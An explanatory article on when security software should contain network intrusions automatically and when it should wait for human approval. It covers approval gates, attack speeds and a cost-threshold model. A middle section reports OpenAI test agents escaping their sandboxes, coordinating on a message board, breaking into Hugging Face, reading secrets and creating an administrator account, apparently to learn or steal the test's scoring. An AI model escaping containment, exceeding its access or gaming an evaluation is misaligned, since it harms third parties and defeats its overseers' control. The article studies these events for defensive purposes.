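# Human approval of automated containment in cyber defense

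## What is automated containment, and what does it mean for a person to approve it?

Automated containment is the use of software to stop a break-in on a computer network from spreading, without waiting for someone to do the work by hand. Containment covers any action with that effect, such as cutting a machine off the network, disabling an account or blocking an address. Most incidents need some form of containment, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), a guide from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST suggests that organizations consider letting their security tools contain some incidents automatically, and recommends that staff keep the ability to choose and carry out containment themselves.

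Software can take these actions within seconds of an alert, even against a computer where nothing is wrong. Many organizations therefore require a person to approve at least some of them first. What that approval involves varies much more than the word suggests.

### From an opened file to an isolated computer

Microsoft describes an intrusion at QNET, a direct-selling company, that shows the whole path on a single office computer. A user opened a malicious file, probably from an email or a download. The file started mshta.exe, a legitimate Windows program that attackers often use because security tools tend to trust it. The program then fetched more code from an address the attacker controlled, and that code ran at 09:23:20.

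Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software flagged the activity. EDR runs on each computer, reports suspicious behavior and can act on it, for example by isolating the machine. It relies largely on behavior such as which program started another, what address a program contacted and what settings it changed. At QNET, two detection engines raised alerts in the same second. One matched a suspicious command, and the other matched the wider pattern of activity to a real attack rather than ordinary use of the tool.

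In many organizations, an alert like this now joins a queue in the security operations center (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. An analyst opens the alert, checks whether an attack really happened, and estimates how bad and how urgent it is. NIST advises against handling incidents in order of arrival, because no team has enough people for that, and suggests ranking them by factors such as how critical the machine is, how far the attack has got and how hard recovery would be. An alert about one ordinary office computer may therefore wait behind several others.

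Once somebody decides the alert is real, the response usually follows a playbook, a written or programmed sequence of steps for one type of alert. Programmed playbooks run on SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software, which links the security tools so that one procedure can search the logs, open a case, have the EDR software isolate the computer, and notify the analyst. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from Australia's cyber-security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, stresses that automated steps do not replace human responders. Searching logs and opening cases disturbs nobody, so the argument over approval concerns steps that change something, such as isolating a computer.

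At QNET, Microsoft's software isolated a computer before an analyst picked up the incident. The software took 102 seconds to correlate the two alerts and choose a response, then started an isolation playbook at 09:25:16 and finished at 09:25:28. Isolation cuts a computer off from almost all network traffic but keeps its security software connected, so analysts can still examine the machine and later release it. This is Microsoft's account of its own new feature, and nobody can know what the attacker would have done with another ten minutes, but the sequence of steps is fairly typical.

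### What each action interrupts, and how to undo it

Isolation stops the intruder from controlling the computer but also keeps the employee from doing most of their work. Every containment action has this double effect, so rollback, which means undoing an action and restoring the earlier state, matters a great deal. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding how much freedom to give security software, treats reversibility as the most important criterion because it "converts an error into a cost".

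Quarantining a file moves it to a locked store where nothing can run it. A patch is a software update that fixes a flaw.

| Action | What it interrupts | The usual way back |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | Nearly all its network traffic, including web access and shared files | Release it from the security console, or let a timer do so |
| Disable an account | Sign-in, and access to everything on the network that the account could reach | Re-enable the account |
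| Block an address | Traffic to and from everyone who uses that address | Remove the block, or let it expire |
| Quarantine a file | Any person or program that needs the file | Restore the file |
| Install a patch | Often a restart, plus any program that relied on the old behavior | Uninstall the patch or return to an earlier copy, which also brings back the flaw |

A patch closes a security hole but does not remove an intruder who has already come through it, so strictly it is not containment. NIST also lists disabling a breached account under eradication, the clean-up that follows containment. But disabling the account also keeps an intruder from using it to spread, and security products offer the action for that purpose.

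The right-hand column describes what happens when everything works. Isolation can be hard to reverse because the order to release a computer travels over a network connection, and isolation removes nearly all of those. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that computers which reach the internet through a web proxy (an intermediate server) may not recover from isolation. Computers behind some VPN arrangements lose contact with the security service. *Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a support page from the security company Red Canary, explains that the remedy is to download a release script made for that one machine, transfer it there, and run it as an administrator. This is inconvenient even for a desktop nearby, and more so for a laptop in another city.

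Isolating one machine can also cut off more than people expect. If the machine is a server running Microsoft's Hyper-V, which hosts several virtual computers on one physical machine, they all lose their network connections too. For such reasons, Microsoft offers narrower versions, including selective isolation, which can leave email and chat working. For a server that the whole organization depends on, such as a domain controller (which checks everyone's sign-ins), the software can block only particular kinds of traffic in particular directions.

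Microsoft notes that disabling an account preserves the user's documents, calendar and mail, which the user can access again once an administrator re-enables the account. Milder options include ending the account's current sessions or forcing a new password. Permanent deactivation is much harsher and is meant for accounts that were never legitimate. Some organizations run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has a working account, and Microsoft cautions that such a script could re-enable a disabled account during an attack.

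Blocking an address is trivial to reverse, but it is hard to know in advance whom the block will affect. Giotsas and Fayed's *One IP address, many users* explains that internet providers and VPN services put many customers behind one address, so a single block may affect hundreds or even thousands of people. Removing the block restores their access but doesn't bring back a customer who gave up and went elsewhere. Quarantining a file less often has effects that can't be undone. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a file* mentions one such case, in which a file quarantined as a network threat may be unrecoverable if the system's temporary permission to reach it has since expired.

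Patches are the least predictable of the five because they change how a program behaves, and problems may appear only later. Ghanem would allow automatic patching only where automated tests and automatic rollback exist, and would start with a small group of machines.

### Three positions for the person

Security writers describe the human role with three phrases also used in the debate about autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, quotes the definitions Human Rights Watch gave in 2012. With a human in the loop, a robot uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it acts under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts with no human input. The definitions also fit a SOC fairly well if "force" is replaced with "isolation".

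Suppose an alert reports that a password-stealing tool has just run on an office computer. Should the software isolate the machine?

**In the loop**, a person approves or denies a containment action before the software takes it. The point where the software waits for the answer is called an approval gate. *Human-in-the-Loop Response Automation*, a tutorial from the security vendor LimaCharlie, shows how to build this arrangement. When a detection rule detects the tool, it posts a question with two buttons in the SOC's chat channel. If an analyst presses Approve, a playbook isolates the computer. If the analyst presses Deny, the playbook leaves the computer connected and tags it for closer monitoring for a day. The rule posts at most one question an hour about any one computer, so that a program that keeps restarting does not flood the channel.

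Someone also has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. LimaCharlie's example treats ten minutes without an answer as a denial. In Elastic's *Human-in-the-loop workflows*, documentation for a rival product, a yes-or-no question stays open for 24 hours by default, after which the step fails. In Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*, a pending file clean-up counts as rejected after seven days. In all three designs, the action does not happen unless someone approves it. LimaCharlie also sketches a variant in which the software asks a second group and, if they don't answer either, isolates the computer even though nobody approved it.

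The designers also disagree on what the approver should see. Elastic's sample message shows an AI model's verdict on the computer, with its reasons, directly above the question. Ghanem's definition of approval requires the person to look at the evidence and form a judgment before seeing what the machine recommends. By that standard, many approvals in working SOCs probably would not count.

When a person is **on the loop**, the software isolates the computer first, within limits set beforehand, and the person watches and can reverse it. This was the arrangement at QNET, where the isolation had a time limit and an operator could lift it at any moment. According to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*, the computer is reconnected after a defined window unless someone releases it sooner. The analyst decides only whether the isolation should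 stand. In principle, a person on the loop can also stop an action before it completes, but at QNET the analyst would have had to notice the playbook and halt it within the 12 seconds it took to run, so in practice they could only reverse the isolation.

When people are **out of the loop**, the same rule isolates the same computer with nobody watching. People wrote the rule's conditions, and they may or may not read the record afterwards. The software may be identical to the on-the-loop version. If the QNET alert had come at three in the morning with no analyst on shift, people would have been out of the loop until somebody arrived, regardless of the term used in the company's policy.

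DiNapoli thinks the whole vocabulary has outlived its usefulness, partly because a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. His example is a car's adaptive cruise control. The driver who sets it is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a manager who approved an isolation rule last month was in the loop for the rule but is out of the loop for an isolation it triggers tonight. The three terms are still usable if one specifies which action they refer to and when it happens.

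Microsoft's security software has a "semi" automation level at which clean-up actions on some or all files wait for approval. Automatic attack disruption, the feature that isolated the QNET computer, does not wait for manual approval at that level, although an administrator could reasonably assume that any drastic action would need it. To exempt a group of computers from attack disruption, the administrator has to choose "no automated response", which Microsoft discourages.

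### Acting wrongly and acting late

A false positive is an alert, or an action taken on an alert, when there was no attack. False positives are hard to eliminate because security software observes behavior and must infer intent. LimaCharlie gives two ordinary causes: a system administrator running a legitimate tool on a server, and a "red team" that the organization has authorized to attack it as a test. LimaCharlie's sample rule matches only the names of three programs, and administrators also use one of them, procdump.exe, to find out why software is crashing. A real rule, LimaCharlie says, would check more, such as whether the command targets the part of Windows that holds passwords. Better rules help, but an intruder using legitimate tools will still look much like an administrator using them. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an automatic response to a wrong inference can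 isolate people or systems that were behaving normally and disrupt a service.

The opposite failure is responding to a correct alert too late, after the intruder has taken passwords or moved to other machines. NIST warns that when responders deliberately leave an attacker alone in order to watch, the attacker could use the time to gain more access or compromise other systems. An approval request left unanswered in a chat channel gives an attacker the same opportunity. Microsoft, which wants its customers to use full automation, has reported that organizations on its semi-automatic setting stayed at high risk because actions waited so long for approval.

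An approval gate prevents some mistaken isolations but gives some intruders more time. In LimaCharlie's workflow, an analyst who recognizes the administrator's tool can press Deny and keep the server online. If an intruder is using the tool and the analyst is at lunch, the workflow adds a monitoring tag after ten minutes but leaves the computer connected. Rollback helps only with mistaken isolation, because a SOC can reconnect a computer but cannot retrieve stolen passwords. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the computer does and how fast the intruder moves. The analyst may also make the wrong decision, in which case the organization suffers both the delay and the mistake.

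## How fast do attacks move, and how long does a human decision take?

Breakout time, the usual measure of an attacker's speed, is how long an intruder takes to get from the first computer they compromise to a second one on the same network. The security company CrowdStrike introduced the measure in 2018. Breakout matters for approval because, until it happens, isolating one machine may be enough to end the intrusion. Afterwards, responders have to find every computer and account the intruder has reached.

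Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, writes that CrowdStrike's reports gave an average breakout time of 1 hour 58 minutes in 2018 and 48 minutes in 2025. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average for criminal intrusions during 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. LimaCharlie's sample workflow allows ten minutes for an approval, which is about a third of that 29-minute average and more than twenty times the fastest case.

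### What the companies measure

Other companies start and stop the clock at different points. Columbus collects several of their figures.

| Interval | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| First computer to second computer | 29 minutes on average in 2025, 27 seconds at the fastest | CrowdStrike, which sells EDR software |
| First access to data leaving the network | 72 minutes in the fastest cases | Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls and other security products |
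| One group's break-in to its handover to another group | 22 seconds at the median in 2025, against more than eight hours in 2022 | Mandiant, Google's incident-response business |
| Start to finish of one AI agent's attack on a decoy server | 12 minutes 42 seconds | Amazon, which sells cloud computing |

All of these companies sell something that a frightened customer might buy, and outsiders can't inspect their data. CrowdStrike's average also leaves out intrusions that ended before the intruder reached a second machine, because those have no breakout time. The average is a poor guide to how often a ten-minute wait would be too long. A few very slow intruders can raise it a lot, so probably more than half of the intruders it covers broke out in under 29 minutes.

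Mandiant's 22 seconds is the time between a break-in and the handover of access to another criminal group, such as a ransomware gang. Mandiant attributes the drop partly to access brokers, criminals who specialize in breaking into networks for others, installing their partners' tools before the handover. The partner still needs time to do damage after arriving. But a SOC could once leave a minor-looking break-in for a few hours because the more dangerous group typically arrived later, and it can no longer count on that delay.

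### Worms and AI agents

Some attacks were too fast for human approval long before attackers used AI. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. *Machine Speed is a lie* (Hutchins, 2026) reports that SQL Slammer, a worm released in 2003, doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one infected machine becomes about 130 within a minute. Slammer reached almost every vulnerable computer in under ten minutes, about when an approval request sent at the start would have expired.

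WannaCry, a ransomware worm, spread to between 3 and 16 million computers in 2017. It encrypted only a couple of hundred thousand of them because Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, triggered a kill switch in its code. The kill switch disabled the ransomware everywhere at once, whereas people approving isolations one computer at a time could not have kept up.

A human intruder looks around, tries something and uses the result to decide what to try next. This is slower than a worm's fixed route, but it works on networks the attacker has never seen. AI agents can work this way too, and much faster. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds.

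In CrowdStrike's example, an Argentine healthcare organization's network defenses blocked an agent's first attempt, but 29 seconds later the agent was trying to reach the domain controller through a database. Seventeen minutes after that, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords that an attacker may be able to crack or reuse). The automatic block therefore gave the defenders half a minute. An analyst who was already watching might have responded during the next seventeen minutes, but one who was asleep or working through a queue would have missed the chance.

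CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, now says that "breakout time is over", and the company is debating what to measure instead. His claim seems premature as a general statement, since most evidence on breakout still comes from human intruders, but it is more reasonable for attacks run by agents. *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes* (Nicole, 2026) reports Meyers's count of 26 such intrusions in 30 days, some complete within minutes.

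The US government's cyber-security agency, CISA, has also responded to numerous incidents involving toolkits such as ARTEX and PentAGI, in which language-model agents automate stages of an attack. The targets included federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. In its alert of 30 November 2026, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, CISA found that the toolkits increase the speed and scale of intrusions but use the same techniques and target the same vulnerabilities as before. The alert includes no timings, so it confirms the direction of the vendors' figures but not their size. Geller (2026), in *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks*, concludes that companies need the same protections, but more urgently.

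### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented attack by AI agents happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are sealed-off virtual computers, but they got out through Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran so that agents could install software packages. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

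*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, an independent evaluator that investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research, judged in August that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. METR also found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

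Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report. The time of the last action on 13 July comes from Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. On-call staff let the test continue. |
| Sunday 5 July | After an outage, responders find that somebody has taken over Artifactory. They take it offline and later rebuild it. |
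| Tuesday 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| Wednesday 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server. |
| Saturday 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server discloses secret settings to an agent. |
| Saturday 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| Monday 13 July, 14:14 | The agents take their last recorded action at Hugging Face. |
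| Thursday 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it. |
| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity involving Artifactory accounts. |
| Sunday 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests. |
| Monday 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face discover that they are investigating the same incident. |

The agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of servers, in under 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 7,677 actions on the Saturday, their busiest day, or about one every 11 seconds. The attack ended when Hugging Face's security team cut off network access, 46 hours after the first command.

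Hugging Face uses a language model to sort security alerts, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits this system with connecting the signals that revealed the break-in. But the system did not raise the priority of the resulting alert or call the person on duty, according to *The agent was cheating on a test*, a reading of Hugging Face's timeline by the security vendor Anzenna.

Hugging Face has not published the time of that alert, so it is unclear how much of the 46 hours a phone call would have saved. Its Thursday announcement said only that the detection happened "earlier this week", which suggests staff noticed on the Monday, the day they cut the agents off. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

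OpenAI's staff had much more time. On 27 June they traced the scanning to agents using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. They advised that there was no need to stop the test, a decision also reported in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The first command on a Hugging Face server came two weeks later.

Responders acted more firmly on 5 July, but the leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A different internal team had seen agents using the board and getting unauthorized internet access in late May. The leaders fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and the tests resumed.

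The alert on 19 July provides the clearest measurement of human response time. It arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and responders began stopping the tests 5 hours 34 minutes later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's own monitoring tool. They also took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted early the next morning, UTC. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

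Even then, OpenAI did not know what its agents had done elsewhere. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

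Both companies had reasons to present themselves well. But breached.company (2026) compared their accounts with those of METR and the maker of Artifactory, and found that all four accounts agree on the forensic evidence.

### How long people take

Few organizations publish how long their staff take to respond, and those that do have usually just had an unusual incident. Examples include Hugging Face, OpenAI and the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), a nonprofit run by volunteers. On 21 September 2026, attackers broke into DIVD's ticketing system through two flaws that had no fix yet, and AI agents then ran the rest of the attack.

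Columbus reports the times that DIVD published. DIVD took 19 minutes to detect the attack, 19 hours to mount a first response and another nine hours to contain it. The volunteers had to assemble in person and work out a plan, so a company with a staffed SOC should do much better. Still, instant detection would have saved DIVD only 19 minutes out of more than a day.

CrowdStrike used to recommend the 1-10-60 rule: detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and remediate it in sixty. This was a target and doesn't show what SOCs achieved. Meyers now calls it "kind of dead", because once the average breakout time fell to 48 minutes, a team could meet the target and still finish after the attacker had moved to other systems.

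According to Hutchins, an analyst first checks the alert and declares an incident. In many organizations, the SOC then has to hand over to other departments, which discuss what to do before anyone removes the intruder. He says the whole process can take days. The 29 minutes have to cover everything from the first alert to containment, so an analyst who takes 25 of them to reach the right verdict may leave too little time to act on it.

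The computer at QNET was isolated 2 minutes 8 seconds after the attacker's code ran, without a human decision. An approval gate would have added the time it took somebody to see the question, understand it and answer. None of the published times covers the decision alone. The decision is probably quick for a single office computer, where the analyst has two buttons and the evidence on the same screen. Most of the delay in these cases seems to come from reaching a person who has both the information and the authority to decide.

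Nights and weekends make this worse. All three of OpenAI's alerts came on a weekend, as did the worst of the damage at Hugging Face. Those were large technology companies with people on call, but rural hospitals and water utilities may employ only a few IT people, with no one on watch at night, as Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens points out in Zurier (2026), *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*. Harry Thomas of Frenos, another security company, adds that whoever gets the alert at a small utility at 2 a.m. may also have to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. Agreeing on containment actions beforehand, as CISA advises, would spare them some of that work.

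### Hutchins's case for prevention

Hutchins thinks security companies are using "machine speed" to sell AI products that won't solve the problem. He has a good historical case, since worms were automated decades ago and CrowdStrike's own graph shows breakout times falling before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. He sees little evidence that AI caused the later falls, and he thinks most criminals don't need AI because their existing methods work well enough.

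Hutchins also doubts that AI attackers are as good as people fear. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills, on a simulated company network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. The model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. Hutchins estimates that each success cost $8,000 to $42,000 and argues that a criminal could hire several people for that.

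His main argument doesn't depend on who is attacking. If an organization takes 30 minutes to remove an intruder and the average breakout takes 29, checking alerts in a millisecond still won't get the average intruder out in time. He would rather stop the intruder from getting anything useful, with defenses that work as well against a fast attacker as a slow one. The Windows feature Credential Guard keeps passwords where even an intruder who controls the computer can't easily read them. Another, LAPS, gives every computer a different administrator password, so one stolen password doesn't open all of them.

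The most direct reply to Hutchins is flyingpenguin's blog post *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, which accepts his recommendations but not his reasoning. It criticizes him for trusting CrowdStrike's 29-minute average while dismissing the finding, from the same press release, that attacks by AI-enabled adversaries rose 89%. It also points out that criminals can't buy Mythos Preview, so its price is weak evidence of what they would pay. They can, however, buy ordinary AI subscriptions. In June the research group OALABS published the session logs of an amateur in Addis Ababa who used commercial AI tools to breach at least fourteen companies, typing requests as simple as "recon this".

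Events since early September have also weakened Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are extremely rare. Columbus notes that by late October CrowdStrike had recorded three times as many intrusions by agents in the second half of 2026 as in the first, and CISA's alert followed in November. Twenty-six intrusions in a month is still a small number for a company with customers worldwide. But the break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can get through a real company's defenses, though that attack used an unreleased model and hundreds of agents working together.

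Hutchins's argument about prevention is stronger. The agents at Hugging Face gained control of several clusters at once because someone had mistakenly given a shared account administrator rights over all of them. Correcting that mistake earlier might not have kept the agents out, but it would have forced them to find another route, which might have given the security team longer to notice. Still, prevention can't remove the need to react. The attacks on DIVD and Hugging Face both began with flaws that had no fix yet. Even for publicly known flaws, the fastest attackers in CrowdStrike's data needed only 35 minutes once sample attack code was available (Cerrudo, 2026, *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds*).

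Hutchins's view of human approval is close to that of the companies he criticizes. Some alerts, such as those for password theft, are rarely false positives. For most of these, he wants EDR software to isolate the computer and lock the stolen accounts immediately, without waiting for human approval. Ordinary EDR products can already do this without a language model. He objects to slow, unreliable AI and to the neglect of security basics.

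### Which attacks leave time for a person

A worm that can spread between two machines will usually have done so before an analyst opens the alert. Any human decision therefore has to be made beforehand, by setting a rule or closing the connection.

Defenders may have between a few seconds and half an hour to stop an intruder, whether a person or an agent, who is already inside and working quickly. An approval gate can work in that time if an analyst is at the console, sees the request at once and has the authority to isolate the computer. Timely approval is plausible for an average criminal intrusion on a weekday afternoon in a well-staffed SOC. It is much less plausible against agents like the one in Argentina, and close to impossible in either case at three in the morning in an organization with no night shift.

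Other decisions allow hours or days, even in a fast attack. Once the security team had cut the agents off, Hugging Face could rebuild servers and replace credentials without rushing. The early stages of an attack can also be slow. On 10 July the agents made only 1,135 of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions, mostly looking around. OpenAI's decision on 27 June about whether to stop an entire test was the kind that people should make, and there were two weeks to reconsider it. The on-call staff had enough time and much of the relevant evidence, but they let the test run.

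## When is it worth waiting for a person?

Waiting for approval is worthwhile when the mistaken actions a person would prevent do more harm, on average, than an attacker does during the wait. A short calculation can compare the two for a given machine. The result varies between machines, so the same alert can justify isolating one computer at once and leaving another connected until someone has looked at it.

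### The break-even point

Suppose EDR software raises an alert about a computer. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *C* the harm done by containing a healthy computer, and *D* the extra damage a real attack does while the approval request is pending. Assume for now that the approver is always right.

If the software isolates the computer at once, the organization loses *C* whenever the alert is false, so the average cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If the software waits, a false alert costs nothing, because the approver presses Deny, but a real one costs *D*. The average cost of waiting is therefore *p* × *D*. Isolating a computer that really is compromised also costs something, but the approver would have isolated it too, so that cost is the same either way and drops out. Acting at once is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *C* is less than *p* × *D*, which rearranges to:

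*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

Put as odds, the software should act at once if the odds that the alert is real are better than *C* to *D*.

Suppose wrongly isolating an office workstation costs $500, because an employee loses a few hours of work and the help desk has to reconnect the machine. Suppose also that if the attack is real, waiting gives the intruder a one-in-ten chance of reaching other machines, which would cost $200,000 to clean up. Waiting during a real attack would then cost $20,000 on average. The software should isolate the workstation immediately if the probability that the attack is real is above 500 / 20,500, or about 2.4%. It should therefore do so even if 19 out of 20 such alerts are false.

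For a payment server, a wrongful isolation costs $200,000 because customers cannot pay while it is offline. With the same $20,000 cost of waiting, the software should wait for a person unless the probability that the attack is real is above 200,000 / 220,000, or about 91%.

*D* should include only the damage done while the software waits for an approver. If a full breach of the payment system would cost $5 million, an approver who answers in ten minutes prevents most of that loss. Using the full $5 million is an easy mistake that would lower the server's threshold to under 4%, and the software would then take payments offline on flimsy evidence.

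*D* therefore depends on who is awake. If a wait as long as OpenAI's five and a half hours on 19 July would cost $500,000, the payment server's threshold falls to about 29%. Fewer customers pay at night, so *C* may fall as well. For some machines, it is cheaper to require approval during the day and drop the requirement when nobody is watching, even though that sounds reckless.

### Approvers who make mistakes

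Suppose the approver approves isolation for half of the false positives. Approval then prevents only half of the wrongful isolations, so the comparison uses $100,000 instead of the server's full *C* of $200,000. The threshold falls from 91% to 100,000 / 120,000, or about 83%. If the approver approved every isolation, approval would prevent no wrongful ones and the threshold would be zero.

Approvers can also deny real attacks, and their time costs money. Let *f* be the share of false positives they approve, *m* the share of real attacks they deny, *M* the further damage from each denied attack, and *T* the cost of answering one request. Acting at once is then cheaper when:

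*p* > ((1 − *f*) × *C* − *T*) / ((1 − *f*) × *C* + *D* + *m* × *M*)

This assumes that the organization eventually discovers a missed attack and then has to isolate the machine. The table adds the approver's failings one at a time.

| What the approver does | Workstation threshold | Payment server threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 2.4% | 91% |
| Approves half of the false positives | 1.2% | 83% |
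| Also denies one real attack in ten, at a further $300,000 each | 0.5% | 67% |
| Also costs $50 in time per request | 0.4% | 67% |

Denying containment of real attacks lowers the server's threshold at least as much as careless approvals do. These error rates are invented, and only measuring real approvers can show how they compare.

The $50 hardly matters for the server, but it can settle the question for a minor action. If wrongly quarantining a file costs $40, because somebody can restore it in a few minutes, then asking costs more than the mistake and never pays, however doubtful the alert. (If an analyst reviews every automatic action afterwards anyway, the organization pays for the time in both cases and *T* drops out.)

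Each request an analyst answers also delays the others in the queue, which raises *D* for all of them. *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems* (Yue and Çakanyildirim, 2007) therefore treats the detector's settings and the handling of its alarms as one problem. A company that makes its detector more sensitive gets more alarms, and it must decide whether to investigate them or reject them outright.

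### Why most alerts are false

A security team needs to know *p* to use the thresholds, but a detector's advertised accuracy is a poor guide to *p*. Suppose a detector catches 99.9% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. If one event in 10,000 is an attack, then 100,000 events contain ten attacks and 99,990 harmless events. The detector flags nearly all of the attacks and about 100 harmless events, so only about ten of its 110 alerts are real, a precision of about 9%.

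Many people would guess close to 99.9%, because they confuse the chance that an attack sets off an alert with the chance that an alert comes from an attack, and ignore how rare attacks are. This is the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out what it meant for a small site with a few dozen users, one security officer and a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records.

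At Axelsson's hypothetical site, even if a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson believed that the security officer would then quickly learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate. The result depends mainly on attacks being rare compared with ordinary activity, which is true of nearly every network.

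If all 110 alerts in the earlier example concern workstations, isolating every machine immediately costs about $50,000 in wrongful isolations, while waiting for a perfect approver costs about $200,000 in damage from the ten real attacks. If they all concern payment servers, isolating immediately costs about $20 million, and waiting still costs about $200,000. A precision of 9% is therefore easily high enough to isolate workstations automatically, but far too low for payment servers.

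It is hard to persuade people to accept the workstation result, however, because ten of every eleven people who lose their connection will have done nothing wrong. Papadaki, Furnell and colleagues (2003), in *Operational Characteristics of an Automated Intrusion Response System*, cite a finding that administrators distrusted automatic responses even when their products offered them, mainly because of what a false trigger could do. If the annoyance leads staff to work around the security software, or managers to switch it off, *C* should include the resulting harm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless.

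More evidence is a better remedy. If a second detector, equally accurate and fully independent, also flags the event, the probability that the attack is real rises from about 9% to 99%, which is enough even for the payment server. Real detectors are rarely independent, though. The two engines at QNET were both reacting to the same program, and an administrator's legitimate command might have set off both. Two such alerts are stronger evidence than one, but probably much weaker than the calculation for independent detectors suggests.

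### How fast the damage grows

How an attack unfolds determines whether an hour's delay does twice as much harm as half an hour's. In *Simulating Cyber Attacks, Defenses, and Consequences*, Cohen (1999) ran millions of simulated attacks, varying the defenders' skill, how long they took to detect and react, and who was attacking.

Papadaki and colleagues report that skilled attackers succeeded 80% of the time when ten hours passed between detection and response. Their success rate rose to 95% with a twenty-hour delay, and after thirty hours they always succeeded, no matter how good the system administrator was. When the response was instant and the administrator was skilled, these attackers almost never succeeded.

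The first ten hours of delay therefore did most of the harm. Suppose a successful attack costs $300,000. By Cohen's percentages, *D* is about $240,000 for a ten-hour wait and $285,000 for a twenty-hour wait, which puts the payment server's threshold at about 45% and 41% respectively. An organization that cuts its response time from twenty hours to ten achieves very little.

These percentages describe simulated attackers from the 1990s, and Cohen discussed how sensitive the results were to the parameters he chose. They also don't cover delays between zero and ten hours, where today's approval requests fall. Because the average breakout time is now 29 minutes, the steep part of the curve has presumably moved from hours to minutes. The curve's shape is still plausible, because a delay helps an intruder most before breakout.

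### From a price list to a moving threshold

Researchers were comparing the cost of responding to an attack with the cost of the attack itself long before language models. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response* (Lee, Fan and colleagues, 2002) used this comparison to decide whether to respond at all. It gave each type of attack a damage score and a response score. An intruder who gained full control of a machine scored 100 for damage and 40 or 60 for response. Someone who only probed the network scored 2 for damage and 5 or 7 for response, so the software should just log the probe.

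They also added a penalty for treating legitimate activity as an attack. If the software wrongly cut off a connection, they suggested setting the penalty equal to the damage from a denial-of-service attack, which makes a machine unavailable, because the legitimate user may lose access in the same way. In the threshold formula, *C* consists of this penalty and the cost of the response.

They tested the idea on data from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had planted attacks in seven weeks of traffic on a simulated military network. Doing nothing would have led to a loss of 38,256 points, while a perfect detector that responded only when it was worthwhile would have reduced the loss to 24,046. Detectors that responded to everything they flagged achieved 71% to 79% of that reduction, compared with 88% to 96% for detectors that ignored low-damage attacks.

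This is good evidence that a response can do more harm than the attack it stops. It doesn't show how much harm waiting does, because Lee and colleagues assumed in the test that a correct response prevented all the damage, however late it came, which amounts to setting *D* to zero. Their decision step also used the detector's verdict without accounting for how likely it was to be right.

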